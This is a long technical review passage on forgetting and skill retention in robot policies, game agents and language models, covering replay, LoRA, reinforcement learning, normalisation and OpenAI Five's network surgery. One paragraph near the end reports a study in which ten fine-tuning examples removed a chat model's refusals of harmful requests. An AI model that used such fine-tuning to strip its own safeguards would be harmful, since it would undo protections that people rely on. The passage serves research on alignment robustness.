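A policy that fails an old task may have lost the skill entirely, or may have kept most of it in a form that no longer produces the right movements. Liu and colleagues tested which of these had happened in Pi0 by swapping parts between checkpoints. They used a buffer of only ten frames per task so that the policy would forget a lot.

One experiment swapped parts between the checkpoints saved after one task and after the next. One combination had the newer vision-language part and the older action expert, and the other had the reverse. On the earlier task, both did worse than the older checkpoint and better than the newer one, so each part had contributed to the loss. Replacing the older vision-language part with the newer one did more damage than replacing the action expert in all four suites, especially in LIBERO-10, which has varied scenes.

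This result doesn't prove that the vision-language part had lost more information, because the two parts were trained to work together and an action expert may fail only because its input now arrives in a slightly different form. The result also can't hold for every VLA. GR00T's vision and language parts never changed, yet without replay it forgot at least as much as Pi0, so its forgetting must have happened in the action part.

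The recovery test is more informative. The researchers took Pi0's vision-language part as it stood after the next task, trained the policy on the earlier task again, and counted the steps until it was back at its former peak. They then divided by the number of steps in the original training:

| Suite | Pi0 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |
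| LIBERO-Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 6.2% | 33% |

Relearning speed compares how long a model takes to relearn a task with how long it first took to learn it. This can reveal a remnant of the skill that ordinary tests miss, like the leftover weight that helped the two-weight controller relearn task A. Pi0 relearned tasks in 6 to 11% of the steps it had first needed. In three suites, the small transformer took longer to relearn a task than to learn it.

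Pi0 relearned each task from its full original set of demonstrations. The test therefore shows that the weights kept something that made those demonstrations more effective, but not that the skill could return without them. The test also didn't include a policy that had learned the next task but never the earlier one, so some of the speed could come from extra practice in similar scenes, although one more task seems unlikely to account for a tenfold gain or more.

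### Ten tasks on physical arms

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on two physical robot arms. They trained all of the roughly 2.7 billion parameters in π0.5. Five tasks used one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Five others needed both arms, such as folding a T-shirt or putting bread in a pot. They recorded 500 demonstrations of each single-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task.

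They scored each attempt from 0 to 100 and gave partial credit for completed steps, so a score of 20 does not mean that the robot succeeded one time in five. After the last task, the average scores were:

| Training | One arm: score | One arm: BWT | Two arms: score | Two arms: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | | 88.0 | |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | | 83.2 | |
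| One after another, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

Without replay, the average score on the four earlier single-arm tasks fell from 99 points when the tasks were newly learned to 18 at the end, and the score for hanging the cup fell to 0. Replay prevented all of this loss and slightly improved scores on the old tasks. These robots all learned by imitation, but *RIFAR* (2026) cites work in which VLAs forgot little when they learned further tasks by reinforcement learning.

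Replay also did better than training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues think the tasks interfere with each other when a policy learns them all at once. In the single-arm case, however, nearly all of the difference comes from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. The two-arm difference is more convincing because it is spread over all five tasks, but the researchers report results from only one random seed.

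The amount of old data was very small. Zhu and colleagues also describe their buffer as 20%, but for them this means 20% of one task's recordings, shared among all the earlier tasks. By the last of the five single-arm tasks, their formula leaves 25 recordings of each earlier one. They tried smaller buffers too:

| Recordings kept of each earlier task, by the last stage | BWT |
|---|---|
| 25 | +1.50 |
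| 2 | +0.25 |
| 1 | −8.95 |
| None | −81.0 |

One complete recording per task was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, but how often training used the recordings mattered more. BWT was −21.1 when 5% of the training steps used old recordings and +1.5 when 20% did. At 50%, performance on old tasks improved further, but the policy learned new ones less well. The 20% setting also increased the training for each new task from 4,000 steps to 5,000. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes replay as resource-intensive for large VLAs.

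Zhu and colleagues then trained the policy on a sequence of ten tasks that alternated between single-arm and two-arm. With the same settings, learning a single-arm task badly damaged performance on the two-arm tasks, because the new demonstrations trained the policy to keep the other arm still. The researchers raised the share of replay to 30% and drew two-arm recordings twice as often as single-arm ones. With these changes, BWT averaged −2.7.

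### Are simulated tests too easy?

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make VLAs look more resistant to forgetting than they are. They give three reasons: the tasks resemble each other too closely, pretraining may have included them, and researchers often use information from future tasks when they prepare the data.

Task similarity does matter when the buffer is small. With 100 frames per task, GR00T's NBT was 0.525 on the varied LIBERO-10 suite and between 0.117 and 0.282 on the others. But the physical and simulated results agree more than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Without replay, Pi0 lost about three quarters of its success on LIBERO-Object, and the physical arm lost about four fifths of its points. With a reasonable buffer, both lost almost nothing. The measures differ, so the comparison is only rough.

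Overlap with the pretraining data is harder to rule out. If a policy had already been trained on the LIBERO tasks, replay might only be refreshing what it learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Pi0 that started from an image-and-text model, with no pretraining on robot data. With 1,000 frames per task, its NBT was only 0.016, so earlier robot training can't be the main explanation for that result.

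It could explain more when the buffer is small. In Chen and colleagues' simulated tests with 100 frames per task, π0.5 had an NBT of 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the suite, while QwenVLA, which had no robot pretraining, had 0.33 to 0.45. But general experience with robot movements could produce the same gap, and the models differ in other ways.

Before training, a program normalises the data by rescaling each joint's movements so that most lie between −1 and 1. It later converts the policy's output back into physical movements. Researchers often choose the scale using data from all the tasks, including those the robot has yet to learn. A robot in use has no data from future tasks, so Zhu and colleagues fixed the scale after the first task.

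*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by largely the same team, found that this worked only because of the order of the tasks. When pressing the button came first instead of stacking bowls, the final single-arm score fell from 97.2 to 45.7. For two arms, changing the order lowered the score from 97.2 to 68.0. Pressing a button requires only a narrow range of movement, so later movements fell far outside the scale.

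Backward transfer (BWT) stayed close to zero in both cases, at 0.1 and −2.1. The policy had not forgotten the old tasks but had learned the new ones badly. BWT can't detect poor learning of new tasks, so a good BWT tells us little without the task scores.

Updating the scale after each task caused a different problem. Suppose an output of 1 means that a joint turns by 2 degrees. If a later task includes larger movements and the program resets the scale to 6 degrees, the same output turns the joint three times as far, so the old skill can fail even if every weight stays the same. With this method, BWT averaged −22.7, even though replay let the policy practise old recordings on the new scale.

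Hong and colleagues got the best results by recording eight general movements before the first task and keeping the normalisation scale from those. Final scores then stayed between 92.7 and 98.4 in all four sequences. The objection about normalisation is therefore serious, but it mainly concerns how well a robot learns later tasks and doesn't show that replay fails to protect earlier ones.

### Old instructions that trigger new tasks

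When the buffer is too small, a robot given an old instruction may carry out the newer task instead. Chen and colleagues taught QwenVLA to put a bowl on a simulated stove, and it succeeded in 43 of 50 trials in one run and 39 of 50 in another. Then they taught it to put the bowl on a cabinet, with 100 frames of the stove task in the buffer. When they gave it the stove instruction again, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 of 50 trials in one run and 49 of 50 in the other.

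The physical arm with the orange showed the same pattern. After learning to put the orange in a bowl, it moved the orange towards the bowl in 12 of 20 trials when instructed to put it on the cutting board. This may be worse for users than stopping or dropping the object, because a competent movement towards the wrong goal is harder to recognise as a fault.

Chen and colleagues compared the simulated policy's responses before and after it learned the cabinet task. In one run, its responses to moments of the stove demonstrations that were missing from the buffer changed 22 times as much as its responses to moments that were in the buffer. In the other run, they changed 68 times as much. Using the stored frames twice as often did not solve the problem, because the policy still had no examples of what to do between those frames.

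A complete recording follows a movement from beginning to end, but frames picked at random can miss short, essential moments, such as the closing of the gripper. This helps to explain why one recording per task helped Zhu and colleagues so much, while 100 separate frames were sometimes too few. According to *PHASER* (2026), giving each phase of a movement equal space in the buffer, and replaying the phases most at risk more often, raised success by up to 31% with the same amount of stored data.

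Chen and colleagues instead used the old policy to generate the missing examples. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the policy. They then paired camera images from the new task with old instructions and trained the policy to respond as the frozen copy did. This required no additional old recordings. On the LIBERO benchmark, average final success rose from 52.7% to 71.5% for QwenVLA and from 82.5% to 89.0% for π0.5.

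They also added EWC to replay for QwenVLA, which then reached 65.9%. Without replay, EWC had helped little in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so protecting important weights may work better alongside old data than in place of it.

After training on all three tasks, the physical arm put the orange on the cutting board in 95% of trials with the frozen copy, compared with 20% under replay alone. The gain was smaller in a simulated kitchen, where average success over five tasks rose from 23.6% to 32.0%.

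## Why does further training leave old behaviour in place?

An ordinary training step reduces the error on the current examples and includes no check on older skills, so old behaviour survives only if the updates happen to leave it intact. There are at least six explanations for why this happens, and only some of them have evidence from robots or game agents:

| Proposed explanation | Where researchers have tested it |
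|---|---|
| Updates miss whatever does not affect the current error | Small test networks, language models |
| A large pretrained network needs only a small change | Simulated robots, language models |
| Reinforcement learning stays close to the old policy | Simulated robots, game agents, language models |
| A skill loses its link to the output but stays in the weights | Language models, with indirect evidence from simulated robots |
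| Early experience outweighs later experience | Game agents |
| Models drift back towards their pretraining | Language models |

### Updates that miss the old behaviour

A training step does not change a weight that has no effect on the current error, which is why the two-weight controller kept part of the behaviour it had learned for task A.

Old behaviour can also survive when every weight changes. If a step on a new input x_new has the error e, it changes the controller's weights by −0.1·e·x_new. The output on an old input x_old therefore changes by

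−0.1 · e · (x_old · x_new)

The bracket multiplies the two inputs number by number and adds the results. Suppose a new task C has the input (1, −1) and the target 1. Task A had the input (1, 1), so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. Training on C moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), which solves C and keeps the output on A at exactly 1 throughout. Training on task B made performance on A worse because B had the input (1, 0), which gave a bracket of 1.

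Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, derive a similar rule for a small network that imitates how language models recall facts. The less the internal representation of a new fact overlaps with that of an old one, the less training on the new fact changes the old answer. They also found that the output weights for an old answer almost stop changing early in the new training. These weights change only while the network still gives the old answer some probability on the new questions, and that probability soon disappears.

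Some weights stay the same during further training because the number format rounds small updates away. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a language model's weights, which might have explained why old skills survive it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced this finding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format used to train many models, which has only two or three significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.75 leaves it at 0.75. When the researchers repeated the training in 32-bit format, the models performed the same, but the updates were no longer confined to a few weights.

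Freezing some of a network's weights does not guarantee that its old behaviour will survive, because the effect of those weights depends on the rest of the network. GR00T lost the ability to do its earlier tasks even though its vision and language parts stayed frozen. The amount of weight change is also a poor guide to forgetting. In a small network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, three measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting.

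### Small changes to a large network

Large networks may forget less because they have more room for changes that miss the old skills. Two random directions in a plane typically overlap by about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a space with a million dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.001. Training updates are not random, however, so Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, measured how strongly they affect weights that matter to earlier tasks:

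E = Σ fᵢ·gᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²

Here gᵢ is the slope of the new task's loss for weight i, and fᵢ estimates how sensitive the earlier tasks are to that weight, much like the importance estimates in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). fᵢ is scaled so that its largest value is 1, which makes E close to 1 if the update falls on the most sensitive weights and close to 0 if it misses them. E averaged 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, and 0.16 for a policy with 12 million. The comparison is a little uncertain because fᵢ is scaled separately for each network, so a single extremely sensitive weight in the larger one would lower its E.

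Pretraining should help too, since a network that can already recognise cups and move an arm has less to learn. In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning a language model usually leaves its existing abilities in place and adds only a small change on top, which they called a wrapper.

Hu and colleagues tested a deliberately thin change on a robot policy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each table of weights W₀ and adds the product of two narrow tables, so that W = W₀ + BA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank of 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. When the policy learned simulated tasks one after another by reinforcement learning with LoRA, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points. When it trained all its weights, success fell by 40.9 points. (These figures are negative backward transfer in points, so 0.3 corresponds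 to 0.003 on the scale used earlier.)

The number of independent directions in which the weights changed mattered little. LoRA with a rank of 512 changed the weights in about as many directions per layer as full training did (303 compared with 325), but lost only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues think full training causes damage by changing a few layers far more than the rest. But its total change was also about ten times as large as LoRA's, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

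Pretraining and LoRA are not enough to preserve earlier skills without the right training method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Pi0 had both and still lost most of its earlier skills when it learned by imitation without replay. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation and kept everything else the same, the loss of earlier skills rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points.

### Learning from the policy's own attempts

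Imitation learning moves a policy towards the demonstrations, however much they differ from its current behaviour. Reinforcement learning can reward only the actions that the policy tries, so the policy's behaviour changes gradually from where it started.

Suppose a robot arm grasps a cup by the rim in 60% of its attempts, grasps it by the handle in 20%, and misses in 20%. If reinforcement learning rewards any successful grasp, the arm might end up at 74% rim, 25% handle and 1% misses. If the arm instead learns from an operator who always uses the handle, it might end up at 1% rim, 98% handle and 1% misses. Both policies succeed 99% of the time, but the second is much further from the original.

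Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) · ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

The sum is over the possible actions y, where π₀(y) is the old policy's probability of y and π(y) is the new policy's. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical, and it grows quickly when actions that used to be common become rare. In the cup example, it is 0.43 after reinforcement learning and 2.74 after imitation. The researchers averaged it over inputs from the new task, so they needed no data from old tasks.

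One test used a small network that had learned from images of handwritten digits and clothing. The network was then trained further on the digits alone, and only had to distinguish even from odd. Any even digit was a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so many different policies could score 100%. The divergence between the network's outputs on the digits before and after this training explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the same measure explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

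The researchers then worked out which correct answers were closest to the network's original ones and trained it to imitate them. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In this experiment, staying close to the original answers is what protects old skills, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. Learning from failures, which imitation cannot do, made little difference, since a version of reinforcement learning that used only the network's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as the usual kind.

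In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise moving away from the old policy, but removing this penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Imitation also caused much less forgetting if the model generated fresh examples for itself before each pass through the data.

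In their one robot test, Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to pick up a can in simulation, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning left the drawer skills nearly unchanged, while imitation learning improved the new skill but made the drawer skills worse.

The results of Hu and colleagues are more extensive. Their VLA learned the tasks of three LIBERO suites in order, by reinforcement learning with LoRA and without any replay:

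| Suite | Success before training | Success after the last task | Loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| Long-horizon | 83.0% | 89.8% | −2.4 |

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time on the Spatial suite:

| Change | Success after the last task | Loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 0.3 |
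| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |
| Policy with 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 |

The loss of 11.4 points understates the small policy's decline. The policy fell from 66.8% to 13.1%, but the measure counts only what a policy loses on a task after training on it, and this policy had already lost most of its ability on the later tasks before it was trained on them.

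These results call for caution because the large policy could already do more than half of the tasks before training. It was improving skills it partly had, which should require a smaller shift than learning new ones. In a harder simulated kitchen, Pi0 also forgot nothing measurable, but it improved only from 18.9% to 29.5%. All of these tests were in simulation.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old skills. Chen, Razin and colleagues built a toy example in which a policy's single cluster of behaviour had to stretch or move to cover a new task. For the same gain on the new task, imitation lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old behaviour and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When old and new behaviour had separate clusters, imitation lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost hardly anything. They argue that language models resemble the case with separate clusters. A robot policy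 that knows only one task may be closer to the single-cluster case.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical condition for keeping old behaviour. If imitation uses only new examples, the policy that fits them best gives the old behaviour zero probability, while mixing in a share λ of old examples raises that probability to λ. Reinforcement learning can avoid this loss without old examples, but the result assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour.

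In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier tests used tasks that were too narrow or datasets that might have been in the models' pretraining data. They trained image question-answering models on five recent, varied tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting.

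Their explanation is that a small divergence on the new task says little about old tasks that are very different. They prove a limit that uses the divergence on the old task instead:

loss of average reward ≤ B·√(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. But measuring D requires inputs from the old task, which developers may no longer have.

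Learning from its own attempts does little to protect an agent's skills in situations those attempts don't reach, which can include later parts of the same game. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in pretrained agents playing NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge. Early in further training, an agent may not reach the later parts of a game that it could already play well. Its weights change to suit the early parts, and it may have lost the later skills by the time it needs them. Standard methods against forgetting helped the NetHack agent score over 10,000 points, compared with a previous best of 5,000 for neural networks.

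### Skills that lose their link to the output

A system can stop showing a skill while most of what the skill depends on stays in the weights. Pi0's fast relearning suggested this, but Pi0 had all the original demonstrations to relearn from.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

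Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so the model could only get them right if the facts were still in its weights. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the training scored 96%. The model still had the facts but no longer produced them when asked, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

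Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%. This suggests that changes in the early layers cause part of the drop in accuracy, but the model still answered more than half of the old questions wrong.

Palit and colleagues describe one way the link can break. They trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, with the answers about each group drawn from a separate list, such as two lists of cities. When they trained it on new people with cities from the second list, it stopped giving correct answers about the first group. Its accuracy on the first group later partly recovered, although the new training never included those answers, and then slowly declined.

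The collapse came from a shift that all the facts shared. Suppose the model gives the correct city, Boston, a score of 5, the other cities on the first list a score of 2, and every city on the second list a score of 1. If training adds 6 to every city on the second list, they all score 7 and outrank Boston, even though Boston is still ahead of the other cities on its own list. Subtracting the 6 restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

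The partial recovery depends on normalisation layers, which hold the size of internal representations fixed. (This is different from scaling a robot's movements.) As the shared shift grows, the part of each representation that distinguishes one fact from another has to shrink. At first this helps with the new facts, because the model's individual guesses about them are wrong. Once the model has learned them, the shift makes its answers worse, and training reverses the shift.

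A repeat of the experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Old facts recovered by themselves when the new ones were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but not when the new ones were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift remained useful and training never reversed it. Removing a single direction from each table of weight changes restored most of the lost facts in this case too, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

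The slow decline has a different cause. Learning each new fact also makes small changes to individual old facts. These changes add up, so longer training eventually erases what the shared shift only hid. Palit and colleagues tested only recall of facts, in one pretrained model, so it is not known whether a robot's lost grasping skill can come back in the same way.

### When early experience outweighs later experience

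In reinforcement learning, early behaviour can persist even when it holds the agent back. A game agent often stores its past play in a replay buffer and trains on it many times. At first the buffer contains only clumsy play, and the network can fit it so closely that it learns too little from better experience later. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) named this the primacy bias.

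One remedy is to replace the weights in the last few layers with new random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer of past experience. The agent loses part of what it learned and has to relearn it from a buffer that now also contains later, better play. With these resets, the average over the middle half of scores for SPR, an agent that plays Atari games, rose from 0.380 to 0.478. The agent kept its old experience through each reset, so the improvement suggests that the problem was in the weights.

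Primacy bias differs from loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, whatever the data. Primacy bias depends on the content of the early data, so a network that had started with better play might have avoided it. Resetting the weights could help in both cases, so an improvement after a reset does not by itself show which problem the agent had.

Methods that protect old skills can make learning harder. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, adding one such method, EWC, lowered final success on the Spatial suite from 81.2% to 66.1%, even though there was almost no forgetting without it.

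Neither problem guarantees that a particular behaviour will last. An Atari agent's early habits persist only until someone resets the layers that produce them, and an agent with poor plasticity can still lose old skills without gaining useful new ones.

### A pull back towards pretraining

Language models may also keep some behaviour because they learned it from far more data. Developers usually pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, then use a much smaller dataset to teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a way of compressing its training data. They calculate that when further training disturbs the weights, the compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the later dataset, the model's fit to the later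 dataset would change about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

A model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour has been called elasticity. In experiments, the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. It occurs only when the model is trained further, so a frozen model does not drift back.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits this account only in part. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its identity to that of an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score on a test with harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Ji and colleagues predict this fragility for behaviour learned from a small dataset. But training on another ten examples, in which the model refused harmful requests, brought the score back to about 99%. The ability to refuse had probably stayed in the weights without affecting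 the output, which is closer to spurious forgetting than to a return to pretraining.

The theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity through the whole course of pretraining and later training. They also left models that process images to future work, so their results do not cover VLAs. The robot experiments of Hu and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Before the new training, their policy succeeded in 51.5% of attempts at a set of tasks that the training would not include. After it learned the new tasks by imitation, it succeeded in only 1.1%, so any elasticity was too weak to preserve those skills.

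## Can learned behaviour be moved to another robot, game or model?

Copying a checkpoint to an identical robot transfers everything the network learned, including its faults. If the game, the network or the robot's body is different, engineers usually have to adapt the parameters or train them further. A model with a different design can't use the old parameters directly, but it can learn from the old model's outputs. In language models, learning from another model's outputs has sometimes passed on traits that nobody could find in those outputs.

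### An identical machine

In every match of Dota 2, a game for teams of five, OpenAI Five ran as five copies of one network, each controlling one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the copies had the same parameters and received nearly the same information about the game. An extra input identified the hero that each copy controlled, which allowed the copies to choose different actions.

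Copying a policy also copies its mistakes. If a policy lets go of a cup too early when the handle points left, a thousand arms with the same checkpoint will do the same, and each will need the repair.

Two robots with identical parameters can still move differently. The program that turns the network's outputs into movements has its own settings, such as the normalisation scale, and the engineer has to copy these too. Two robots of the same type also differ physically. If the second robot's camera points one degree to the side, a cup 60 cm away appears about 1 cm from its true position, which could be enough to make the robot miss the handle. Worn gears leave play in a joint, and a worn gripper pad has less friction.

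Calibration measures some of these differences and corrects them in the robot's software, outside the network. A policy that tracks the gripper as it approaches the cup can also correct small errors on the way, unlike one that replays a memorised path.

### A changed game and a larger network

While OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, Valve, which publishes Dota 2, released versions of the game with new items and abilities. OpenAI's developers also gave the agent new inputs and actions and enlarged its network. After many of these changes, the old checkpoint no longer fitted the new network, so the developers wrote tools to convert the parameters, a process they called surgery.

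In the simplest case, the inputs and actions stay the same and only the inside of the network changes. The new policy π̂ must then give every action the same probability as the old policy π:

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

Adding an input changes the observation, so Berner and colleagues required the old and new policies to match for the same game state rather than the same observation. In any given state, the new policy had to act exactly as the old one did, even though it received more inputs.

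They achieved this by giving the new inputs weights of zero. After learning task A, the two-weight controller from earlier outputs 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. With a third input, it outputs

0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0·x3

This is the same number whatever the value of x3. The controller can still learn to use the new input, because each training step changes the third weight by −0.1·error·x3. A random starting weight would have changed the output immediately, and the resulting errors could have destroyed existing skills.

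The developers added neurons inside the network with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights set to zero. The new neurons therefore had no effect on the next layer at first, and the random weights kept them from all learning the same thing. This method didn't work for the network's main memory layer, which feeds its output back into itself. When the developers doubled that layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, they used random weights small enough not to weaken the agent noticeably.

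Converting an agent's weights cannot guarantee that it keeps its skill when the game changes. A policy trained on an older version of Dota 2 usually coped with a new version and adapted through further training, but new actions could cause problems. At first, a script decided when a hero should "buy back", which means paying to return to the game after dying. When the developers handed this decision to the network all at once, the network made it badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused the action, and its overall skill dropped. To avoid this, the developers introduced new actions in a slowly growing share of the training games.

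OpenAI's developers performed over twenty "surgeries" on OpenAI Five in ten months, along with many unsuccessful attempts. They moved it to a new version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions.

### What did the old parameters cost?

After the match, the developers trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights on the final setup:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
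| Game and network | Changed repeatedly | Final setup throughout |
| Training period | Ten months | Two months |
| Computing for weight updates | About 770 PFlops/s-days | About 150 PFlops/s-days |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

One PFlops/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and was still improving when the developers stopped it.

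One possible explanation is that parameters learned for early versions of the game limited OpenAI Five's later performance, much as early experience can outweigh later experience in the primacy bias. The agent did keep obsolete inputs, set to constant values, because surgery could add parts to the network but could rarely remove them without changing the policy.

Berner and colleagues discovered by accident that 128 parameters left in the network by an abandoned experiment were harmful. Setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unaltered version, but random changes to them always made it worse. The developers could not explain why zero in particular helped.

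But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inherited parameters. Rerun never trained on the earlier setups, so it spent all its training on the version of the game that the two agents played against each other. It also had the large network from the start, while OpenAI Five began with about 43 million parameters. Rerun's learning rate and other settings followed a simple plan based on what the developers had learned from the first agent, whereas OpenAI Five had trained through many experiments with those settings, some unsuccessful. A better test would be to continue training OpenAI Five on Rerun's plan for another 150 PFlops/s-days. If it still lost to Rerun, the old parameters would be a more likely cause.

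The order of the changes may even have helped OpenAI Five. When the developers trained an agent with every item available from the start, its skill fell as it began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. They suspect OpenAI Five avoided this problem because they added the item only after switching all five heroes to a fully shared reward.

Rerun also depended on the earlier work to train with so few resources. The developers roughly estimated that starting again after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months. Inheriting parameters made sense while the setup kept changing, even if a fresh start was better once it stopped changing.

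### A different body

A policy that outputs joint angles for a six-joint arm can't directly control a seven-joint arm. Researchers often avoid this problem by having the policy output the movement of the robot's hand, which each robot's own controller converts into joint angles.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to pool more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. It described each action with seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. But the numbers could represent positions or speeds depending on the robot, and the axes were not aligned between robots, so the same seven numbers could produce very different movements.

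Training on the pooled data still helped. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that its policy RT-1-X improved success rates by an average of 50% across five robots over methods developed separately for each. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, RT-1-X beat the original method in four of five settings with little data, but where data were plentiful it did not beat a policy trained for the specific robot. Recordings from other robots were therefore most useful when a robot had few of its own.

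Even when robots share training, researchers need to test whether a skill learned on one works on another that never practised it. They can do this by choosing tasks that appear in only one robot's data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, describes tests in which a two-armed Franka robot was given tasks such as opening drawers. These required movements found in the data from another robot, ALOHA, but not in Franka's own.

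Three results from 2025 and 2026 show how much can transfer with different amounts of preparation:

| Source of the skill | New robot | Training data from the new robot | Success on the new robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA 2, two arms | Franka, two arms | A small amount, for fine-tuning | 63% |
| UR3, one arm with six joints | Flexiv, one arm with seven joints | None mentioned | 62.2%, compared with 63.9% on the UR3 |
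| CobotMagic | ARX | No demonstrations of the tested tasks | 55.0% |

The Franka result comes from *Gemini Robotics* (2025). In familiar conditions, the fine-tuned model did about as well as a policy trained for a single task, or slightly better. It did much better than that policy when the researchers changed the lighting, the background, or the objects' starting positions or shapes. Its earlier training therefore mainly helped it cope with change.

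*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports almost no loss from the change of arm in its UR3 and Flexiv results. The conditions were favourable because the policy described movements of the hand, and the researchers kept the scenes the same and left out the external camera. Leaving out the camera may have made the change of arm less visible to the policy.

*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes the ARX test, in which the model had to draw skills such as stacking from related but different tasks on another robot. The model used a unified action format that represented corresponding movements the same way for every robot. When the researchers replaced this format with a plain list of each robot's numbers, success fell to 7.5%. Keeping part of the format raised it only to 12.5%. Even the full model stacked the blocks in only five of ten attempts, so the test is evidence that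 the format helps a lot, but not that skills transfer reliably.

Earlier training can also help a model learn to control a very different robot. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that a model pretrained on one- and two-armed robots learned better on a simulated humanoid, although it still needed training data from the humanoid. Another survey, *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), describes transfer as especially hard between a gripper and a hand with fingers, or between a fixed arm and one on a moving base.

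A success rate also leaves out the work that engineers did before the test. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) lists work that may still be needed on a new robot: connecting plans to skills the robot can perform, matching the policy's outputs to the robot's controls, establishing stable contact with objects, and making sure the robot can stop safely and recover from failures.

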